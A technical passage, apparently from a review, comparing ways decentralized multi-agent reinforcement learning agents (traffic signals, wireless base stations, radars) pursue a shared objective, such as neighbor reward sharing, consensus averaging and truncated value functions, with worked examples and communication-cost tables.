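| Messages between agents | Forbidden | Allowed between neighbors |
| Common goal | The shared reward | The average of all private rewards |

A shared reward can carry information about the other agents. For example, two agents might each receive the sum of their contributions. If the reward is 8 and one agent can observe that it contributed 3, it can calculate that the other contributed 5. With more than two agents, it can calculate only the total contribution of the others.

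The survey also covers agents that have individual rewards and are supposed to maximize the sum. Jiang and colleagues explain that because no agent can find out what the others receive, each can pursue only its own reward, and the aim becomes a Nash equilibrium instead of the highest total. Agents that may not exchange information must therefore find out how the group is doing from the shared reward or something else in their surroundings.

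The MACE paper defines fully decentralized learning as allowing no communication, and describes its own method as decentralized learning with limited communication because each agent sends one number per step. MACE's agents also receive a shared reward from the environment, which the paper doesn't count as communication. On a street, delivering that reward would also take one number per agent per step, and collecting the data to compute it would take at least as many more.

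### Five questions about a decentralized system

Since the label settles so little, it is more useful to ask what the agents share:

- **Reward.** Who measures its inputs, who computes it, and how does it reach each agent?
- **State.** Can each agent make its observation with its own sensors, or does it need data from others? Does it still need them after training?
- **Network parameters.** Does each agent train its own network? Agents that share one have to exchange updates or send their data to a common trainer. Even a small network can have thousands of parameters, compared with a single number for a reward.
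- **Replay data.** Does each agent learn from its own stored experience, or from a common store that includes what the others observed and did?
- **Clock.** Do the agents have to act, measure or change their exploration rates at the same time? A global reward requires at least a common numbering of steps.

*Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (Iradukunda, Élégbédé and Gaba, 2026) simulates a base station that chooses one of four power levels for each user's signal. More power gives a user a faster connection but can interfere with other users' signals. The joint reward is the sum of all users' data rates minus a penalty for the total power.

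In the first system, independent Q-learning, each user has a separate network that receives only the strength of that user's channel. In the second, called REGNN-lite, one network receives the strengths of all channels and computes four values for each user. The table compares both with the Athens traffic grid of Pei and colleagues from 2025:

| | Independent Q-learning (wireless) | REGNN-lite (wireless) | Athens traffic grid |
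|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Joint reward, computed by the simulator | Joint reward, computed by the simulator | Sum of nine local rewards, computed by the simulator |
| State | Own channel | All users' channels | Own approach roads and the phases of neighboring signals |
| Network parameters | Separate | Shared | Shared |
| Replay data | Each update needs only the user's own data and the joint reward | One store with all users' channels and power levels | Pooled experience of all nine signals |
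| Clock | All users act in the same step | All users act in the same step | All signals act in the same simulation |

Only the first system is independent in its state and parameters, but it depends on the joint reward as much as the second does. If its networks ran on the users' phones, every phone would need the total of all data rates and power levels after each step. In this design, however, the base station already sets every power level, so it could run all the networks and compute the reward itself. It would still need to know the strength of each channel, and Iradukunda and colleagues assume this information is perfect and arrives without delay.

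Independent learning therefore reduces the number of values to compute in this system, but not the amount of communication. With ten users, a single network with one output for each joint action needs about a million outputs, while ten separate networks need 40 in total. REGNN-lite also needs only 40, even though it uses data from every user, so a central method can achieve the same reduction.

The independent networks didn't gain much from their free joint reward. When the users' signals interfered, the networks reached the following total data rates, in bits per use of the channel:

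| Method | Three users | Five users |
|---|---|---|
| Random power levels | 1.14 | 1.32 |
| Same fixed power for everyone | 1.29 | 1.38 |
| Independent Q-learning | 1.30 | 1.37 |
| REGNN-lite | 1.48 | 1.60 |
| Central network that predicts only the immediate reward | 1.77 | 2.02 |

Independent Q-learning did about as well as a fixed power level, which requires no learning, although Iradukunda and colleagues call it competitive with the strongest central learners at these sizes. The reward includes more than the data rate, so the independent networks may have saved some power. Part of the gap may also arise because a user's network doesn't observe whether the other channels are strong or weak, and the best power level depends on that.

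With several base stations, computing the joint reward would take extra work. The same paper introduces a simulator with seven cells, each with one station and one user, where every station's signal interferes with reception in the other cells. Each learned policy observes only its own channel. To train the policies on a joint reward outside a simulator, the operator would have to combine data from all seven stations at every step.

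The Athens signals still need messages from their neighbors after training, because they observe the neighbors' phases. Yamaguchi's agents from 2025 could each compute their own reward, but they all shared one network and one store of experience.

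## Pursuing a global objective without a central reward calculation

If the global objective is the sum or average of local rewards, agents can pursue it without a central aggregator. The methods differ mainly in how much the agents communicate, from exchanging nothing to sending their neighbors everything they have learned at every step.

### Local rewards only

The simplest method is ordinary Q-learning with local rewards. It requires no messages between agents, and it avoids the noise that slowed Bagnell and Ng's learners when they received a global reward. But an agent can raise its own reward in ways that lower the rewards of others.

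Suppose signal A sends its traffic down a short, nearly full street to signal B. A can release its queue or hold it back. Each signal's local reward is minus the number of cars waiting on its approach roads.

| A's action | Cars waiting at A | Cars waiting at B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 4 | 25 | 29 |
| Hold | 14 | 8 | 22 |

Releasing the queue raises A's reward by 10 and lowers B's by 17, so it makes the total worse by 7. In general, when agent i changes its action, the global objective G changes by

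ΔG = Δrᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Δrⱼ

An agent with a local reward learns only from the first term. If the two terms have opposite signs and the second is larger in magnitude, the agent learns the wrong action. A better learning rule can't correct this, because nothing that A measures depends on what happens at B.

A could still learn to hold its cars if the jam eventually backed up to its approach roads. Suppose this happens 20 steps later and reduces A's reward by 30. With γ = 0.9, the discounted loss is 0.9²⁰ × 30, or about 3.6, which is less than the immediate gain of 10. With γ = 0.99, the discounted loss is about 25, so A would hold the cars. But if the jam spreads down a side street and never reaches A, no discount factor will lead A to hold them.

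Local rewards work well if an agent's actions hardly affect the other agents, or if whatever helps the agent also helps them. A designer has to check whether either condition holds. A city could do this by measuring total travel time on a few days before and after training, which takes far less equipment than computing a global reward every five seconds.

### Sharing rewards and observations with neighbors

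Agents can take nearby effects into account by adding their neighbors' rewards to their own:

rᵢ' = rᵢ + w Σ rⱼ

The sum runs over agent i's neighbors, and w sets how much their rewards count. With this reward, releasing the queue changes A's reward by 10 − 17w, so A learns to hold its cars if w is above about 0.59. A lower weight leaves A with the wrong incentive, and even with a weight of 1, A's reward doesn't reflect a jam two blocks away. The agents' rewards also generally differ, so guarantees for teams with one common reward don't apply.

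Guo criticized global rewards for relying on a central unit and tested neighbor sharing in the same thesis, posted online as *Decentralized Deep Reinforcement Learning for Network Level Traffic Signal Control* (2020). Each of 16 signals in a simulated four-by-four grid trained its own deep Q-network under one of three schemes. The benchmark was Max Pressure, a rule that normally gives a green light where the queue entering an intersection most exceeds the queues on the roads ahead.

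| What neighboring signals share | Reduction in delay compared with Max Pressure |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.78% |
| States | 33.72% |
| States and rewards | 34.55% |

The scheme that shared both also shortened queues by 10.91%.

Nearly all the benefit of sharing came from the states. Signals that shared states had about 24% less delay than signals that shared nothing. Sharing rewards as well reduced the remaining delay by only about 1%, which could be due to chance. State information from neighboring roads probably helps predict arriving traffic, whatever reward a signal receives. The result is some evidence against the view that local rewards are the main obstacle to coordination, at least on this grid.

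The comparison with Max Pressure is less informative than the comparison among the three schemes. In Guo's setup, Max Pressure reduced to serving the longest queue, so it ignored the roads ahead. It also did better with a maximum green time of 40 seconds, so the advantage of the learned policies depends on how Max Pressure is configured. Because Guo used the test traffic to choose a weight in the reward, the learned policies may do less well on other traffic.

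Signals that share states have to keep sending them to their neighbors after training, because each signal's policy takes its neighbors' states as input.

#### Weights that fall with distance

An agent can also take the whole network into account while giving distant agents less weight. In 2019, Chu and colleagues did this for traffic signals with a reward of the form

rᵢ' = Σⱼ α^d(i,j) rⱼ

Here d(i,j) is the number of road links between signals i and j, and α is between 0 and 1. Each agent learns only from its local reward if α is 0 and receives the global sum if α is 1.

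For a signal in the corner of a four-by-four grid with α = 0.5, its own reward and those of its two neighbors make up 57% of the total weight, and the rewards of all signals up to three links away, including its own, make up 92%. The lower weights also reduce noise. If the signals' rewards vary independently and by the same amount, the other 15 signals add noise of 3.9 times the standard deviation of one reward when α is 1, but only 0.9 times when α is 0.5.

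The drawback is a weaker incentive to avoid harming others. In the example with signals A and B, α = 0.5 is below the threshold of 0.59, so A would release its cars. The full formula also uses the reward of every signal in the network. To avoid collecting all these rewards, a designer has to ignore signals beyond some distance.

#### Learning how much to share

Agents can also learn the weights. In a method that Yi and colleagues introduced in 2022, each agent divides its reward between itself and its neighbors. One policy chooses the shares, and a second chooses actions to maximize the reward that the agent ends up with:

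rᵢ' = Σ wⱼᵢ rⱼ

The weight wⱼᵢ is the share of agent j's reward that goes to agent i. Each agent's shares, including the one it keeps, add up to 1, so sharing doesn't change the total reward. If A and B each give half of their reward to the other, releasing the queue changes A's reward by 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 17 = −3.5, and A learns to hold its cars.

An agent can't tell from its own reward whether a particular way of dividing rewards helps the group, so the agents have to exchange more than the rewards themselves to learn good shares. The shares also keep changing during training, which makes each agent's reward another source of non-stationarity.

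### Averaging what the agents have learned

Consensus methods let agents learn about the whole network by exchanging information only with their neighbors. The agents repeatedly average their value estimates instead of sending rewards, so information about each reward gradually spreads.

Kar, Moura and Poor (2012), in *QD-Learning*, noted that methods for cooperative agents often assume that every agent knows the global cost at every step. If the agents are far apart, this would require communication among all of them. In QD-learning, each agent knows only its own cost. Written for rewards instead of costs, the update is

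Qᵢ(s,a) ← Qᵢ(s,a) − β Σ [Qᵢ(s,a) − Qⱼ(s,a)] + α[rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(s',a') − Qᵢ(s,a)]

The sum runs over agent i's neighbors, and a stands for the action of the whole system. The β term pulls the agent's estimate toward those of its neighbors. The α term is the ordinary Q-learning correction, computed from the agent's own reward.

The example with two signals shows why both rates matter. Suppose that both signals keep values for A's two actions, ignore future rewards, and use small, constant rates. A's estimates then settle near these values:

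| β divided by α | A's value for releasing | A's value for holding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.0 | −14.0 |
| 1 | −11.0 | −12.0 |
| 10 | −14.0 | −11.1 |
| 100 | −14.4 | −11.0 |

Without averaging, A learns its own rewards and prefers to release its cars. If β equals α, A still wrongly prefers to release them, because its own reward keeps pulling its estimates away from B's. Once β is large enough, both signals' estimates approach the average rewards, −14.5 for releasing and −11 for holding, so A prefers to hold.

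Kar and colleagues therefore let both rates fall over time but make α fall faster. Ignoring constant factors, α could be 0.001 and β about 0.25 after 1,000 visits to a state-action pair. They prove that every agent's table then converges, with probability 1, to the optimal values for the average cost of the whole network.

The proof requires the system to visit every state-action pair infinitely often, as in ordinary Q-learning. Communication links may fail at random, and the network may be disconnected at every moment, as long as it is connected on average. Links that are working must transmit numbers exactly.

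Two other assumptions are much more restrictive. Every agent has to see the full state and know the action, and a remote controller chooses that action. In one of the paper's examples, sensors in different rooms of a building measure how far the temperature is from its target, while a single controller runs the heating. With QD-learning, the sensors can learn the best heating policy without a center that collects their costs and computes the global reward, but they don't control the heating themselves.

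The size of its tables also makes it hard to use for traffic signals. If each of 16 signals had only three possible local states and four phases, each table would need 3¹⁶ × 4¹⁶ entries, or about 180 quadrillion.

#### Networked agents that choose their own actions

Zhang and colleagues removed the remote controller and the table in their 2018 work on networked agents. Their algorithms are actor-critic methods, in which each agent has a policy, called the actor, and a value estimate, called the critic. The critic estimates the value of a joint action with a function Q(s,a;ωᵢ), whose parameters ωᵢ can be far fewer than the entries in a table. Each agent updates them in two steps:

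1. It learns from its own reward: ω̃ᵢ = ωᵢ + βδᵢ∇Q(s,a;ωᵢ)
2. It averages the result with those of its neighbors: ωᵢ ← Σ cᵢⱼω̃ⱼ

The learning error in the first step is

δᵢ = rᵢ − μᵢ + Q(s',a';ωᵢ) − Q(s,a;ωᵢ)

where μᵢ is a running average of the agent's own rewards. It replaces the discount factor because the agents maximize their long-run average reward. The symbol ∇ marks the direction in which a change in the parameters raises the estimate fastest.

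The weights cᵢⱼ determine how much each neighbor counts. One common choice sets the weight between two neighbors to 1/(1 + d), where d is the larger of the two agents' neighbor counts, and each agent gives the remaining weight to itself. For example, a corner signal in a four-by-four grid gives each of its two neighbors a weight of 1/4 and itself 1/2. To compute these weights, the signal only needs to know how many neighbors each adjacent signal has, in addition to its own count.

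The actor compares the value of the joint action with the average value if the agent drew a new action from its policy while the others kept theirs. This serves much the same purpose as a difference reward, but the agent calculates the comparison from its own critic.

Zhang and colleagues proved convergence for linear critics, whose estimates are weighted sums of fixed features of the state and joint action. If the policies stay fixed, all the agents' parameters converge to the same values, which describe the average reward of the whole network. If the policies also learn, but more slowly than the critics, the policies converge near a local optimum if the features can represent the true values well. The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, and a local optimum can be much worse than the best joint policy.

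The second algorithm in the paper comes closer to replacing the central aggregator directly. Each agent fits a function R(s,a;λᵢ) to its own rewards and averages the parameters with its neighbors:

λ̃ᵢ = λᵢ + β[rᵢ − R(s,a;λᵢ)]∇R(s,a;λᵢ), then λᵢ ← Σ cᵢⱼλ̃ⱼ

The function that best fits all the agents' rewards at once also best fits their average. Each agent therefore gets its own estimate of the global reward and uses it to update its policy. In the example with two signals, both would learn that the average reward is −14.5 when A releases its cars and −11 when it holds them, without sending each other their rewards.

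Both algorithms require every agent to observe the full state and the joint action, and the policies still need the full state after training. Each traffic signal would therefore need the queues and phases at all 16 intersections, and only its reward could stay private.

The algorithms never transmit rewards, but an agent may be able to infer a neighbor's. In a network of two agents, each agent knows what the other's parameters were after the last averaging step. From the next update, it can calculate the other's learning error and, if it knows the learning rates and starting values, the reward. This is harder in larger networks, because an agent doesn't usually see all the messages that its neighbor receives.

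#### How long agreement takes

Information takes at least six rounds of averaging to travel between opposite corners of a four-by-four grid. With one round every five seconds, a jam in one corner can't affect the estimates in the other for about half a minute.

Exact agreement takes longer, because with the weights described above, the most persistent pattern of disagreement shrinks by only about 13% per round. Averaging the rewards from a single step until 99% of this disagreement was gone would take 33 rounds. Consensus algorithms avoid this by carrying their estimates over from step to step. The signals' value estimates then only have to agree in the long run, and no signal ever computes the global reward for any one step.

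### Ignoring distant agents

In *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, Qu, Wierman and Li (2019) studied large networks in which each agent influences only its immediate neighbors at each step and the global reward is the average of all local rewards. They proved that an agent can ignore everything more than κ links away, with an error that shrinks exponentially as κ grows.

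The reason is a combination of delay and discounting. If influence travels one link per step, an agent κ + 1 links away can't affect agent i's reward until κ + 1 steps have passed. By then, the discount factor has reduced the reward's weight to γ^(κ+1). If local rewards lie between 0 and r̄, then changing the states and actions of all agents beyond κ links changes the value of agent i's future rewards by at most

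r̄γ^(κ+1)/(1 − γ)

The decay is faster if each agent's situation soon stops depending on how it started. If this dependence shrinks by a factor of μ per step, the discount factor γ in the numerator becomes γμ.

Each agent learns a truncated value function for its own reward, using only the states and actions within κ links:

Qᵢ(near) ← Qᵢ(near) + α[rᵢ + γQᵢ(near') − Qᵢ(near)]

Here "near" stands for the states and actions in agent i's neighborhood, and "near'" for those one step later. All agents keep their policies fixed while they learn these values. Each agent then adjusts its policy to raise the sum of its own value and those of the agents within κ links. With κ = 1, signal A would include B's value in this sum and could learn to hold its cars. With κ = 0, the method needs no communication and amounts to independent learning with local rewards.

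The table shows how the error and the resources needed for learning change with κ on a four-by-four grid, assuming each signal has three local states and four phases. The errors are upper bounds, expressed as a share of the highest possible value, with γ = 0.9. The last column assumes μ = 0.5 and a constant of 1 in the condition on how quickly each agent's situation stops depending on its starting point.

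| Links included (κ) | Signals in the largest neighborhood | Table entries for that neighborhood | Error limit, discounting only | Error limit, fast forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12 | 90% | 16% |
| 1 | 5 | 248,832 | 81% | 7% |
| 2 | 11 | 743 billion | 73% | 3% |

With discounting alone, the guarantee is of little use here, because the error limit is still 73% when the neighborhood covers most of the grid. Fast forgetting makes the guarantee much more useful, but the table for κ = 2 is already impractical. The method suits large, sparse networks better. In a city with thousands of intersections on a square grid, a neighborhood with κ = 1 still contains only five signals, so each table stays the same size as the city grows.

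Qu and colleagues also bounded the error of the learned policies. During training, the policies approach a point where small changes bring little improvement, up to an error proportional to ρ^(κ+1), where ρ is the rate of decay. But the bound also contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁵, which is 100,000 for γ = 0.9. Even with ρ = 0.45, as in the last column above, offsetting that factor would take about 14 extra links. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound. Like the result for networked agents, the theorem concerns local improvements and doesn't guarantee the best joint policy.

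With this method, no agent needs to see the full state, and after training each agent acts on its local state without exchanging messages. During training, however, an agent needs the states, actions and value estimates of the others in its neighborhood. The designer also has to know which agents influence which others. The algorithm is again an actor-critic method, because a Q-learning agent would need its neighbors' states to find the largest entry in a truncated table.

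#### Signals that weaken with distance

Wireless systems seem well suited to this approach because radio signals weaken as they travel. *Signal attenuation enables scalable decentralized multi-agent reinforcement learning over networks* (Suttle, Sharma and Sadler, 2025) applies it to a network of radars that track a flying target. Each radar chooses its transmission power. Its reward is the strength of the signal it receives from the target, divided by the sum of noise and interference from other radars.

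If each radar maximized only its own reward, the same problem would arise as at the two traffic signals, because more power always improves a radar's own reward while increasing the interference at the others. Suttle and colleagues instead maximize the sum of the rewards, subject to limits on the power used in each neighborhood. They approximate each reward by counting only interference from radars within κ links, and they derive error bounds for the resulting value and policy updates.

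The power levels don't affect how the radars or the target move. A radar's choice therefore affects the others only through interference, without the chain of later effects that a traffic signal can cause. However, the radars' policies use information from their neighbors, so the radars have to keep communicating after training.

Suttle and colleagues assume in their analysis that changing one radar's policy has only a limited effect on the reward of any radar outside its neighborhood. They suspect they could prove this for their model but leave the proof to future work.

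A small effect on each distant radar also doesn't guarantee a small effect overall. Interference that travels directly between two radars falls with the square of the distance, more slowly than the exponential decay in Qu and colleagues' theorem. Suppose radars on a large square grid transmit at equal power, and one near the middle causes one unit of interference at each of its four adjacent radars. It causes at most 0.2 units at each radar three to ten links away, but there are 208 of these, and the interference at them adds up to at least 5.7 units, more than at the four adjacent radars. Ignoring everything beyond two links could therefore leave out a large part of the interference, unless the radars use waveforms that hardly interfere with one another.

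### Comparing the costs on one grid

A four-by-four grid has 24 pairs of adjacent signals. If both signals in every pair send each other a message, one exchange takes 48 messages, compared with 32 for a central aggregator. The methods differ more in what these messages contain and in what else the signals have to know:

| Method | Messages per step while learning | Content of each message | Other information needed | Information needed after learning |
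|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central aggregator | 32 | One number | None | None from others |
| Local rewards | 0 | None | None | None from others |
| Neighbors' rewards | 48 | One number | None | None from others |
| Neighbors' states and rewards | 48 | One observation and one reward | None | Neighbors' states |
| QD-learning | 48 | One table entry | Full state and joint action | Full state, for the controller |
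| Networked actor-critic | 48 | All critic parameters | Full state and joint action | Full state |
| Truncation with κ = 1 | 48 | One state and action, with values to follow | None | None from others |

QD-learning needs only one number per message because every agent updates the same table entry at the same time. The networked agents have to send every critic parameter because one update can change them all. If a critic has 1,000 parameters of 32 bits each, 48 messages contain about 1.5 million bits, compared with about 1,000 bits for the central aggregator's 32 numbers.

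Sharing the full state adds more messages. Passing each signal's observation through the grid to the 15 others would take 240 messages between neighbors per step, unless the signals bundled observations. A center could distribute the same information with 32 larger messages, but the system would then depend on a central unit again.

Counting messages can understate the communication a center needs, because messages to a center usually travel farther than messages between neighbors. If the center were at one of the four middle intersections and the signals relayed every message separately, sending the rewards there and back would take 64 transmissions between neighbors. If every signal had a direct mobile connection to the center, the count would stay at 32.

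The signals could also be arranged in a tree, where each would add its own reward to the subtotals from the signals below it and pass the result upward. The signal at the top would obtain the exact total after 15 messages, and 15 more would carry it back to the other signals. This takes fewer messages than any other method in the table that gives the signals information about one another. It works for any reward that the signals can combine step by step, such as total waiting time. But the signal at the top is still an aggregator, and a single broken link cuts off every signal below it.

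Neighbor exchange therefore doesn't generally reduce communication. One advantage is that messages travel only a short distance, so adjacent signals can use a cable or a weak radio instead of a connection to a distant center. Short distances also matter for battery-powered sensors, and Kar and colleagues give limited energy as one reason not to send every cost to a central computer.

Consensus also avoids a central aggregator's single point of failure. If a link fails, information can take another route, and the signals can keep learning as long as the network remains connected on average. Consensus offers less protection against a signal that sends false values, because averaging spreads them to the whole network.

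Consensus also lets agents with different owners cooperate without revealing their rewards. For example, delivery companies whose robots share a warehouse might agree to exchange parameters but refuse to report their profits. They would still have to reveal their robots' states and actions, which may be just as sensitive.
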